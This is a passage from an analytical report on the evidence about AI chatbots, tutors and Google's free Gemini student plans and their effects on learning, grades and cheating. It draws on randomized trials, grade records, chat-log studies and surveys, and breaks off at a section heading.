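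- Some had "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with AI if the class had it | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The often-quoted 17% loss is a 5.4-point drop in exam scores, from 32.1 to 26.7, or about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without changing exam scores. So its safeguards prevented the harm, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook.

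The researchers considered two explanations for the loss. GPT-4 might have taught students wrong methods, or students might have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The first was plausible because GPT-4 often got the practice problems wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 problems, it was right 51% of the time, according to their preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

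The study concluded that the main problem was students using GPT-4 as a crutch, rather than its mistakes. If the mistakes had caused the harm, scores should have fallen most on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for reasoning mistakes, which were by far the most common kind. The question they used for this test was also the message students sent most often.

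Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that even high achievers were too optimistic.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding the answer and in having been given it. The trial therefore doesn't quite support the common conclusion that AI is safe if it withholds answers. Guided Learning also withholds answers, but it hasn't been given the solutions to an ordinary worksheet. However, a 2026 model needs that help much less than GPT-4 did.

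The practice problems also counted toward students' final grades, so, as in Nottingham, students could benefit from a correct answer even if they didn't understand it. The same is usually true of graded homework.

### Steering students toward tutor use

Students who delegate work to AI may differ from those who don't, so a better test is to give every student the same AI and steer a randomly chosen group toward using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish and Nottingham ones. In four of them, steering raised scores on a later test taken without AI.

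| Setting | How the researchers steered students | Gain over the same AI without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkish high school | hints in place of answers | 0.18 SD |
| Econometrics, university in Chile | written guidance | 0.22 SD |
| Construction engineering, undergraduates | a set sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD |
| Reading comprehension, secondary schools | students had to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
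| Programming, university in Munich | a tutor that gave step-by-step support | none detectable |
| Esperanto, University of Nottingham | written advice | none detectable |

The 0.78 SD gain comes from the smallest of these experiments, with 95 students in three groups, so it's probably an overestimate. The other gains are modest and fairly similar. In Munich, students with either the special tutor or ordinary ChatGPT did better on a 90-minute Java exercise than students with no AI, but neither group did better on the unaided test afterwards.

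The Chilean trial is the most relevant to a giveaway because its author, Gallegos, tested encouragement and guidance separately. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) describes an AI assistant built for one econometrics course and tested in seven sections of it. Encouraging students to use the assistant before the midterm led more of them to use it but didn't make them value it more. The gain in the table came from telling students how to use it. J-PAL concludes in a post about the trial, *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, that "access alone may not be enough".

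Small obstacles to getting solutions from AI may also affect how much students learn. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024), by Lehmann and colleagues, reports two laboratory experiments in which German university students learned to program. Students who asked ChatGPT for explanations learned more, while those who asked it for solutions learned less. Copying and pasting made it easier to ask for solutions. Students with Gemini can paste in a whole problem set in seconds on a phone or laptop.

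The University of Copenhagen (2025) reported that students learned more with ChatTutor, a purpose-built tutor, than with ChatGPT or no AI. It found this first among 175 students and then among 234 high-school students.

But making AI harder to reach isn't always better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam from economics textbook excerpts. One group could use an AI tutor from the start, and another had to read alone for ten minutes first. According to Contractor and Reyes's comparison, the first group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the textbook, while the second scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutor worked from the assigned readings, much as Gemini Notebook works from a student's own documents, so this is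 one of the more encouraging results for Google's tools.

### A model of tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes use a small economic model to explain how the same chatbot can help one student and hurt another. In the model, a student divides her effort between reading and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and the quality of her essay depends on her writing and what she knows. An AI tutor increases what she learns from each unit of reading. If AI writes the essay, her own work no longer affects its quality, so she has less reason to do any.

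With nearly every quantity in the model set to 1, it comes down to two lines:

knowledge = (1 + t) × reading + writing

essay quality = writing + knowledge

Here *t* is the extra knowledge that the AI tutor adds to each unit of reading. The student values a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality equally. Each extra unit of effort costs her more than the last, so she stops when the next one isn't worth it. If *t* is 0.5, the model gives these results:

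| | Reading | Writing | Knowledge | Essay quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI as tutor | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| AI as tutor, and AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | whatever the AI produces |

A student who writes her own essay benefits from what she learns in two ways, because she values knowing it and because it improves the essay. When AI writes the essay, only the first benefit remains, and she reads half as much. The writing she still does is mostly note-taking. Each page she reads now teaches her more, but she ends up knowing less than she would have without AI. She would know as much only if *t* were 1, meaning that the tutor doubled what she learns from each page.

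A student might delegate her essay even if the AI writes worse than she does. In this example, her own essay would score 10.5, but she would delegate to any AI that could score at least about 7.4, because of the effort it saves. If she valued knowledge twice as much, the AI would have to score about 11.6 before she would delegate.

This suggests a mixed result for a subscription with a stronger model. Contractor and Reyes note that a more capable model increases both the tutoring gain and the quality of the AI's essay. More students would be happy to submit the better essay. Which effect is larger depends on the student. A finished essay is of little use to someone studying for the MCAT, but it may be all a student wants when she is finishing a required course outside her major.

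The model's numbers are only illustrations, and the researchers built it to fit results they already had. It also treats delegation as all or nothing, so it doesn't cover the 20 Middlebury students who mixed tutoring with delegation. Those students kept much of their gain.

### Comparing the effects

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 randomized experiments, not counting their own, that compared students who had AI with students who didn't and then tested both groups unaided. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Google's Sierra Leone trial is one of the 14.

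The table shows most of the range.

| Experiment | Students | Effect on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Dental skills, Wuhan, one week | 187 | +0.67 SD |
| Radiation biology, Cyprus | 70 | +0.52 SD |
| Orthopedics review, Jinan University, one week | 110 | +0.40 SD |
| Economics reading, Berlin, unrestricted tutor | 334 | +0.34 SD |
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone, Guided Learning | 1,423 | +0.26 SD |
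| English, Nigeria, after-school sessions | 759 | +0.24 SD |
| Esperanto, Nottingham, ChatGPT alone | 572 | +0.04 SD |
| Java programming, Munich, ChatGPT | 275 | −0.01 SD |
| Pediatric cardiology, Sun Yat-sen University, two weeks | 77 | −0.07 SD |
| Mathematics, Turkey, GPT Base | 839 | −0.19 SD |

The average may be too high. The published estimates have a simple average of about 0.36 SD in the seven experiments with fewer than 200 students and about 0.09 SD in the seven larger ones. This pattern often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The small experiments also differ in other ways (four were in medicine or dentistry), so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in effects.

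The average also combines very different products and ways of using them. Teachers guided the sessions in Nigeria, the tutor in Berlin had the textbook, and GPT Base and GPT Tutor gave different results within the same trial. The results for Middlebury, Nottingham, GPT Base and the Munich students who used ChatGPT are more relevant to what ordinary Gemini does for a student working alone. Those four range from −0.19 to +0.28 SD.

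Some other experiments don't belong on the list because students still had AI when the researchers measured the results. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with Bocconi University in which ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 students on a real assignment. In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025), students in an operations research course could use AI both in class and in the exam. The researchers nevertheless warn in their subtitle of "Decreasing Knowledge and Over-Reliance".

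### AI designed by the instructor

In the largest trial with college students, AI improved learning, but the students didn't choose the AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with 42 instructors who taught 7,200 students in subjects such as statistics, data analytics and optimization. Each instructor designed an AI tool or activity for their own class and was then randomly assigned to introduce it at once or wait at least a term.

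The instructors commonly built coaching agents that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and guides to the course materials. Some had students interview AI characters that played the stakeholders in a business problem.

The researchers compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes, then compared the changes between the two groups. In supervised exams, students in classes with the new AI scored 0.32 standard deviations (SD) higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). When the researchers treated each class as a single unit, the gain was 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51). The exam results come from 4,768 students in 44 classes, counting a class again if it took part in another term.

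The lower figure is probably more reliable because it comes from class averages, which covered every student. The 0.32 estimate comes from student-level data, which in classes with the new AI left out students who didn't consent to sharing their scores, about a fifth of the average class. If weaker students were more likely to refuse, that estimate is too high.

After the trial had begun, the researchers also dropped ten classes whose exams weren't secure against AI. This was sensible, but they hadn't planned it in advance. The instructors were volunteers with technical support and workshops, and they knew which group they were in, so some may have put more effort into the class as a whole.

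The experiment tested instructors' plans for using AI rather than access to it. To count as a treatment, a plan had to go beyond what students were already doing with AI, so simply allowing ChatGPT on homework didn't qualify. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the gain is on top of whatever students got from chatbots by themselves. A free subscription is much closer to allowing ChatGPT on homework than to the plans that were tested.

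A student can copy part of this approach by uploading her syllabus and slides to a study notebook, which gives Gemini much of the same material as an instructor's tutor. But Gemini lacks the instructor's knowledge of the mistakes students usually make in the class, and nobody assigns the practice. Use was uneven even in the classes the researchers studied. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once", and another saw use rise as deadlines approached.

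Google had a small part in this trial. Its Rapid Innovation Team helped the researchers develop Faculty Twin, a platform where instructors could set up their AI agents. So a university that wants these results from Google's technology might do better to support its lecturers than to advertise the free year.

Building AI into a course doesn't guarantee a gain, either. Liu and colleagues tested AI tutoring built into courses in another randomized university trial from 2026, cited by Li and colleagues, and the estimated effects were negative. Li and colleagues think their own results differed because their instructors designed the AI themselves, but their trial was too small to show which designs worked.

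### Trials of a free offer or a paid plan

*The GPT Surprise* (2024), by Nie and colleagues, reports a trial that randomized something like a giveaway among 5,831 students in a huge online programming class. The researchers emailed 3,581 of them an offer of free access to ChatGPT through a special website. About 78% opened the email, but only 539, or 15% of those emailed, clicked the link.

The offer reduced students' engagement with the course, but students who accepted it seemed to do better on the exam. The exam result is uncertain because students with and without the offer sat the exam at different rates, so the scores no longer come from comparable groups. When the researchers published the study in 2025, they changed "increased" in the title to "may increase".

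The low take-up matters because it shrinks the average effect of offering a tool. If 15% of students use a free tool and gain 0.2 SD each, the average gain among everyone offered it is 0.03 SD. More students would probably claim a subscription from Google in 2026, but claiming one takes only a few minutes and is weak evidence of how they'll study.

None of these trials compared a paid AI plan with a free one, and there may be no published trial that did. The Nottingham experiment comes closest, because the researchers planned to give both AI groups a paid ChatGPT account, but students had it for about 20 minutes and the comparison group had no AI.

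The missing trial, comparing AI Pro with free Gemini, would be hard to run because the effect is likely to be small. If AI Pro raised exam scores by 0.05 standard deviations more than free Gemini, researchers would need about 6,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for earlier grades. They would also have to stop students in the free Gemini group from claiming Google's offer.

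### A year of use and newer models

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and few tested students more than a week after they had used AI. The free year covers two semesters, during which students may develop better or worse habits. A student might learn that asking AI for explanations helps her pass exams. She might also stop writing first drafts, which an experiment with a 35-minute session could not detect.

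Students in a laboratory also can't give in to the main temptation, which is to finish early and do something else. At Middlebury, both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes because they couldn't leave early. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result doesn't show that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

The gain could easily disappear if students use AI to finish sooner. One session without AI raised test scores by about 1.02 SD, and AI added 0.28 SD, so students with AI learned about 27% more in the same time. If learning is proportional to time, a rough calculation suggests that a student with AI would learn as much in about 27 minutes as in 35 minutes without it. If AI lets her finish in 20 minutes and she stops studying then, she learns less than she would have in the full session without AI.

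GPT-4 got only half of the Turkish practice problems right, and current models would get nearly all of them. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points, compared with an average of 14 points across all problems. The estimated loss on the matching exam problems was 3.5 points, slightly smaller than the average loss and not clearly different from zero. These results suggest that a more accurate chatbot would raise homework scores far more, but there is little sign that students would learn more from it.

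Some evidence suggests that the choice of model matters little. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combines many studies, found no significant difference between model versions or between short and long interventions. The reviewers suggest that the older models could already handle most course tasks. But the review compared models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which differ much less from each other than from the models of late 2026.

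Newer tools could also change how students use AI. The free year includes study notebooks, which begin with a quiz and so push students toward retrieval practice, unlike an empty chat box. The American plan also includes Gemini Spark, which can carry out a task over many steps and makes delegation easier than it was for anyone in these experiments.

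## Grade records, chat logs and surveys

When nobody directs them, students use AI both to understand their coursework and to get out of doing it. Grades have risen a little in some courses that rely on take-home work, and two large studies found that students now finish homework faster and do worse on supervised tests. None of this evidence comes from randomized trials, so the causes are less certain than in the experiments. But the records cover students in ordinary courses for years, much longer than most experiments last.

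### Grades in courses with take-home work

Grades were already rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. Researchers instead compare grade changes in courses where AI can help with the graded work and courses where it mostly can't. Suppose the average grade rises from 86 to 88 in courses graded on essays and from 82 to 83 in courses graded on supervised exams. Subtracting the 1-point rise in the exam courses from the 2-point rise in the essay courses gives an estimated AI effect of 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if grades in both kinds of course would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT.

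*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) studied the grades of about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. After ChatGPT's release, grades in courses with a lot of take-home work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points more, out of 100, than grades in exam courses. The gains were largest at the bottom of the grade distribution, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%. These averages include students who didn't use AI. For those who did, the researchers estimate a gain of 3.5 points in the first year.

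The best-known American result appears much larger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied 319 courses at a selective public university in Texas and measured the share of tasks in each syllabus that were writing or coding. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course with only such tasks than in a course with none.

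Few courses are at either extreme, though. Writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13). The actual share of A grades in these courses rose from 44% in fall 2022 to 48% in fall 2025.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, question whether AI has inflated grades much. They used records from a public university in the Midwest and found an effect between almost nothing and 0.07 points on a 4-point scale.

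| | Israel | Texas | Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | about 37,000 students | about 507,000 course enrollments | 138,386 students |
| Years | 2018–19 to 2023–24 | fall terms, 2018 to 2025 | fall 2016 to fall 2025 |
| How the researchers measured exposure to AI | at least 40% of the grade from take-home work or presentations, against at most 10% | share of tasks that are writing or coding | share of the grade from unsupervised work |
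| Effect on the average grade | +0.6 to +1.3 out of 100 | +0.12 out of 4 | +0.01 to +0.07 out of 4 |

The Midwestern range depends on whether the pandemic's effect on grades would have lasted without AI. Relative to grades in the courses least open to AI, grades in the most open courses fell by 0.06 points between 2020 and 2022, and from 2023 they were 0.01 above their pre-pandemic level. If the pandemic's effect had worn off by then, AI raised grades by 0.01. If it would otherwise have lasted, AI also made up the lost 0.06, for a total of about 0.07. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, but they rule out an average rise above 0.11, which is less than half the step from B− to B.

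They also point out that a course in the Israeli study can change groups when its instructor changes the assessment, and that the study's strictest comparisons show no clear effect. The results do weaken when Hausman and colleagues match each take-home course with a similar exam course. The second-year gain then falls to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The three studies differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves. If the pandemic's effect had worn off, the chance of getting an A at the Midwestern university rose by 10.7 percentage points in the courses most open to AI, close to Chirikov's 13. However, that chance had been rising for years before ChatGPT, and under the other assumption the increase is only 3 points. The Midwestern syllabus archive also omits some large programs, including business and computer science, while business,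 mathematics and computer science make up about a third of the Texas courses. AI has probably raised some grades at all three universities, but by too little for most students to notice on a transcript.

### Why a higher grade need not mean more learning

To check whether the Texas students had learned more, Chirikov compared courses where homework counted heavily toward the grade with courses where it didn't. If AI had made students better writers and programmers, grades should have risen in both. Where homework counted for little, greater exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. In homework-heavy courses, the increase was 16 points larger. Instructors might have become more lenient about homework for some other reason, but they would have had to do so mainly in courses with writing and coding, just after ChatGPT appeared.

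The difference-in-differences method can also miss learning. If AI tutoring raised every grade by 2 points, the comparison would subtract those points as part of the general trend. If delegation made students worse at exams, take-home courses would appear to gain even if their grades hadn't changed. In the earlier example, essay grades could stay at 86 while exam grades fell from 82 to 81, and the method would still estimate an effect of 1 point.

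Hausman and colleagues tested more directly whether students had learned less by following them into their second year. Those who had started university after ChatGPT's release scored 9.2 points lower in exam-based courses than earlier students had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the courses, the gap shrank to about half a point, which could have been due to chance. They conclude that AI experience may undermine students' unaided skills. That is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

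In the Midwest, grades still ranked students much as before. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 points on the SAT went with a grade about 0.21 points higher in the same course. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no sign that this link weakened more after ChatGPT's release in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in other courses. It should have if all students were handing in AI essays of similar quality. But strong students might also use AI more skilfully, which would preserve the ranking without anyone learning more.

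### Faster homework and weaker exams

Records of how long students spend on homework come closer to showing what has changed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving points and lines on the screen.

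Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. To check whether students had just become quicker at word problems, the researchers also looked at the platform's college placement test. Students sped up on that test's word problems only when they took it unsupervised.

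On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval, a fall of 2% to 44%) because it uses only 6,698 answers to questions the platform had assigned at random. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance from 60% to about 74%. A college that relied on the unsupervised tests would mistakenly conclude that its students were getting better at algebra.

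ALEKS doesn't record whether a student has a chatbot open, so the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS. Still, it's hard to think of another change that would affect word problems but not graphs, start in late 2022, and reverse under supervision.

The largest reported losses come from China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county for up to 30 months. In June 2025 the pupils reported the month they had started using AI, after teachers told them to check their accounts' registration dates. The researchers compared changes in each pupil's scores after that month with changes among pupils in the county who never started using AI.

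Six months or more after they started using AI, pupils' homework scores were up by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to about 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down by 20%. Scores on high-school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, with the full drop taking about two years. On the monthly exams, scores fell by about 5% among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and by about 30% among those who used it for five hours or more.

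The losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished assignments fastest. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, which was quicker than even the fastest non-users. These pupils had high homework scores and low exam scores. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Strömberg and colleagues warn that the link between time spent and exam scores isn't necessarily causal, since pupils who work longer may have stricter parents or know better ways to study with AI.

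The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. A 20% fall is 1.4 SD, compared with 0.19 SD for the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial. Averaging exam scores over many subjects narrows their spread, which inflates the fall when measured in SD, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. The time pupils saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time, so for scores to fall this much, they would have to be learning less in other ways too. The researchers suggest that pupils may also have used AI for smaller weekday tasks, and learned less in class because they had skipped the practice.

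Pupils might also have turned to AI because they were ill or losing interest, and their scores might have fallen anyway. But only five pupils who weren't using AI had a fall that large within six months, so illness is unlikely to explain the whole result. The small number also shows how extraordinary the result is. Comparing the county's entrance-exam results with those of similar counties where fewer pupils used AI would be a useful check.

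### What students ask chatbots for

In the largest published classification of student chats, 47% were direct requests to solve a problem or produce something, with little discussion, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, started with about a million conversations and kept those that were academic, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. Peters (2025) reports in *Empowering Educators* that this left about 574,000. Anthropic sorted them by whether the student wanted a problem solved or something produced, and by whether the student worked with Claude or made a direct request. Each of the four combinations made up 23% to 29% of the chats.

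The number of messages in a chat is a poor guide to whether the student learned anything. A student who directly asks what an enzyme does may learn from reading the answer. But students also made direct requests for answers to multiple-choice questions and for text to be reworded to get past plagiarism detectors. According to The Decoder, Claude did much of the thinking even in some of the collaborative chats.

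The logs from the Middlebury experiment are more favorable. Among students who were free to use ChatGPT, 56% asked it to explain something, 29% asked for a draft, 23% had it edit their writing, and 16% had it summarize a reading, according to Contractor and Reyes. These students couldn't leave the laboratory early, so they had less reason to delegate than students with several assignments due. The same caution applies to the supervised lessons in Sierra Leone, where only 5% of the chat was about getting solutions.

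OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people of all ages test themselves. The learner made an attempt in 58% of these and asked for practice in 51%. These percentages cover only chats that OpenAI had already counted as self-testing, so they don't show what share of all student chats involve practice. OpenAI says it can't yet tell how often coursework chats are productive practice rather than a search for quick answers.

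OpenAI's figures show that students' use follows the school calendar. Americans send more than 460 million coursework messages a week at the peak of the school year and about 180 million in summer, and activity rises on Sunday evenings. Much of the demand seems to come from assignments. If Gemini users behave the same way, many students will open it when work is due and they are more tempted to ask for an answer than a hint.

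This matters for Guided Learning because students have to choose it. OpenAI launched a similar setting, study mode, in July 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that students could use ordinary ChatGPT instead, and that OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to require study mode. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) notes that OpenAI's team accepts that the standard version can work as an "answer machine".

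OpenAI's report gives no figure for how many students turn on study mode. Google could show how much students use its own tool, Guided Learning, by publishing the share of student chats that begin in it and the share that switch to an ordinary chat before the problem is finished. Without those numbers, it would be unwise to assume that most students who claim the free year will use Gemini as a tutor.

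### Who already uses AI

Most students already use AI, so a free plan can't introduce many new people to it. Adair and colleagues (2025, cited in Strömberg and colleagues) found that 84% of upper-secondary students in the United States had used generative AI for schoolwork. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) found that more than 80% of surveyed students at a selective American college had adopted it within two years of ChatGPT's release. These students were more likely to use it for explanations and feedback than to produce finished work.

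Some surveys give much lower figures because they count use differently. Mowreader (2025), cited by Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, puts weekly use among students at 42%. This doesn't conflict with the higher figures, since a student who used ChatGPT only twice before an exam would count as a user in those surveys but not as a weekly user.

| Who | When | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
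| Students at a selective US college (Contractor and Reyes) | within two years of ChatGPT's release | use of generative AI | over 80% |
| Students at the Israeli university (Hausman and colleagues) | surveyed in spring 2025 | use for coursework by fall 2024–25 | 100% |
| US upper-secondary students (Adair and colleagues) | 2025 | use for schoolwork | 84% |
| Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 (Strömberg and colleagues) | June 2025 | had started using generative AI | about 80% |
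| Students (Mowreader) | 2025 | weekly use | 42% |

The Israeli figure is probably too high, because people who never use AI have less reason to answer a survey about it. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025) mentions estimates that nine in ten students use AI in their assessments, which is closer to the other surveys' results. The Chinese survey is the most complete. It reached about 90% of the county's secondary pupils, and more than 96% of responses were valid.

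It also reports that pupils from families earning 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than those from the poorest families. For families earning over 30,000 yuan, the gap was only 7 points, so use did not rise steadily with income. Many of the pupils used free apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Boys and girls were almost equally likely to use AI (82% and 80%), though boys reported using it for longer.

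These surveys count students who use AI, whether or not they pay for it. If 85% already use it, a giveaway could add at most the other 15%, and nearly all of them had access to the free version of Gemini before August. Some of them don't want to use AI. Others may lack a reliable laptop or internet connection, which a subscription doesn't provide.

The free year narrows the gap between students who can pay for a stronger model and those who can't. Chirikov warns that unequal access to more capable AI could make grades harder to compare. Suppose two students both use AI on a take-home project that counts for half the grade, and the one who pays $19.99 a month for AI Pro scores 6 points higher because of the better model. That adds 3 points to the student's final grade. If both students have AI Pro, this unfair advantage disappears, even if neither learns anything extra.

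The gap returns after twelve months for students who can't afford to renew, and requiring a payment method may exclude some of the poorest students. Students outside the United States also benefit less because they get the weaker AI Plus.

Teachers and parents worry more about lost skills than about access. Strömberg and colleagues report that, in a 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues for the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 70% of both groups feared that AI might weaken students' academic skills. Students are more optimistic. At the Israeli university, students rated AI's effect on their future productivity at almost 3 on a scale from −5 to 5, while faculty rated it at about 0.6. But when Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how AI affects learning, most described both a benefit and a harm.

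### Cheating and how courses are graded

In surveys designed to make honest answers easier, 20% to 34% of college students admit to having used AI to cheat. Rismanchian and colleagues cite these surveys but note that the results don't show whether students cheated once or every week. In ordinary surveys, high-school students report about as much cheating as before ChatGPT, possibly because they don't count what they do as cheating. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* cites evidence that students often don't regard AI-assisted work as a breach of the rules, and that universities' inconsistent policies confuse them.

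The 59 students in a Brown University course averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 48% on a supervised final, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. Three of them fell from 100% to zero. Their professor, Serrano, threw out the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade. The final may have been harder and covered more material, so AI may not explain the whole drop, but a class that had earned 96% without AI would be unlikely to fall by half.

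Most courses have changed much less. At the Midwestern university, unsupervised work made up at most half of the typical student's grade before the pandemic. That share reached nearly 100% in the fall of 2020, fell to about 60% by ChatGPT's release, and then stayed between 50% and 63%. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues see no sign that instructors have abandoned take-home work, though syllabi wouldn't show whether instructors who kept essays had started asking students about them in class. In Israel, 40% of faculty said they hadn't changed their courses because of AI.

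In Texas, 63% of the courses Chirikov studied had a written AI policy by fall 2025. A policy should help students who are confused about what the instructor allows, but it doesn't stop anyone from using AI at home. AI-writing detectors also make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays, a university that checked 20,000 of them would accuse about 200 innocent students.

Changing the grade weights is more effective, and it greatly increases the marks a student loses by delegating work to AI. A student with Brown's average results, 96 on take-home work and 48 on the exam, finishes with 77 if take-home work counts for 60% of the grade and 58 if it counts for 20%. With the 20% weighting, a student who had used AI to practise for the exam would do much better than one who had used it to produce answers.

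Supervised exams have a drawback too, which is that they test what a student can do in two or three hours. That suits algebra better than a research paper or a large program. Instructors can keep the longer work and add a short conversation in which students explain how they did it. At ten minutes per student, these conversations take five hours for a class of 30 and 50 hours for a class of 300, so large courses are likely to fall back on exams.

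### What Gemini Spark adds

Gemini Spark, the agent in the American plan, could make cheating take less effort. With an ordinary chatbot, a student has to copy each question, read the reply and put the answer in the right place. In principle, a student could tell Spark once to open the course site every Thursday, read the new discussion question and post a reply.

Google may block some of these requests, and course websites may try to keep agents out. But instructors can't count on either, and other companies sell agents too. Agents also weaken some protections that worked against chatbots. Students couldn't easily give a chatbot the ALEKS graph problems because there was no text to paste and they had to move objects on the screen. An agent that can see the page and click on it may be able to read the problems and move the objects itself.

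Agents could also make cheating harder to detect. Rismanchian et al. and Strömberg et al. both relied on homework that students finished suspiciously fast, but a student could tell an agent to spread a 10-minute problem set over an hour. Some instructors ask for a document's editing history as proof that a student wrote it gradually, but an agent that types a paragraph at a time might leave a convincing history.

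An agent can't take a supervised exam on paper, like those Serrano gave. Online courses are the most exposed to cheating with agents, because their students may live hundreds of miles from any exam room. The practical choices for these courses are remote supervision, local test centers or a live video conversation about the work, all of which cost more than the unsupervised quiz they would replace.

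## Why Google gives the subscription away

Google probably gives students the subscription mainly to win long-term users, though the free year also gives many of them better tools than they would have paid for. Neither Google nor its parent company, Alphabet, has published what the free years cost or how many students later pay. The best available evidence is the terms of the offers, Alphabet's statements to investors, and research on other subscriptions.

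### Earlier free plans

The August 2026 offer follows several others.

| Announced | Where | Plan | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US | Google One AI Premium, the forerunner of AI Pro | through finals in spring 2026 |
| May 2025 | US, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, UK | AI Pro | a school year |
| July 2025 | India | AI Pro | 12 months |
| August 2025 | US, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea, Brazil | AI Pro | 12 months |
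| Terms of October 2025 | 56 countries and territories | AI Pro | 12 months |
| August 2026 | US | AI Pro | 12 months |
| August 2026 | more than 140 other markets | AI Plus | 12 months |

Woodward (2025), in *College students in the U.S. are now eligible for the best of*, told Americans to sign up before 30 June, so the first to sign up got about 13 months. Google then added India, in *Students in India Just Got a Gemini Upgrade* (2025), and the countries listed in *Back to school 2025* (2025). That October, one set of terms covered 51 countries and territories, from Canada to Zimbabwe (Google, 2025). Another set covered five more, including the US and the UK (Google, 2025).

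The deadlines were confusing. Both sets of October terms gave a deadline of 9 December 2025, but Google's UK store page listed 3 November. Google's *AI training and tools for Students* gives 6 October as the date the offer ended "in your region", but Americans could claim a free year until 30 April 2026.

In 2026 Google more than doubled the number of countries where students can get a free year, but nearly all of them get a cheaper plan than the one offered in 2025. Indian students, who got AI Pro in 2025, now get AI Plus, according to Google's *Start the academic year with one year of Gemini, on us*. Students across Africa also get AI Plus, according to Okosi's *One year of Gemini, on us for students* (2026). In the US, AI Plus costs a quarter as much as AI Pro.

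Students outside the US can take the new offer even if they had a free year before. The August terms left this open, but on its student page for AI Plus, Google accepts people "whose 2025 AI Pro trial has expired". This suggests that Google didn't expect many of these students to start paying. If most of them had been about to renew, a second free year would have cost Google a lot of income.

### How many students signed up, and how many people pay

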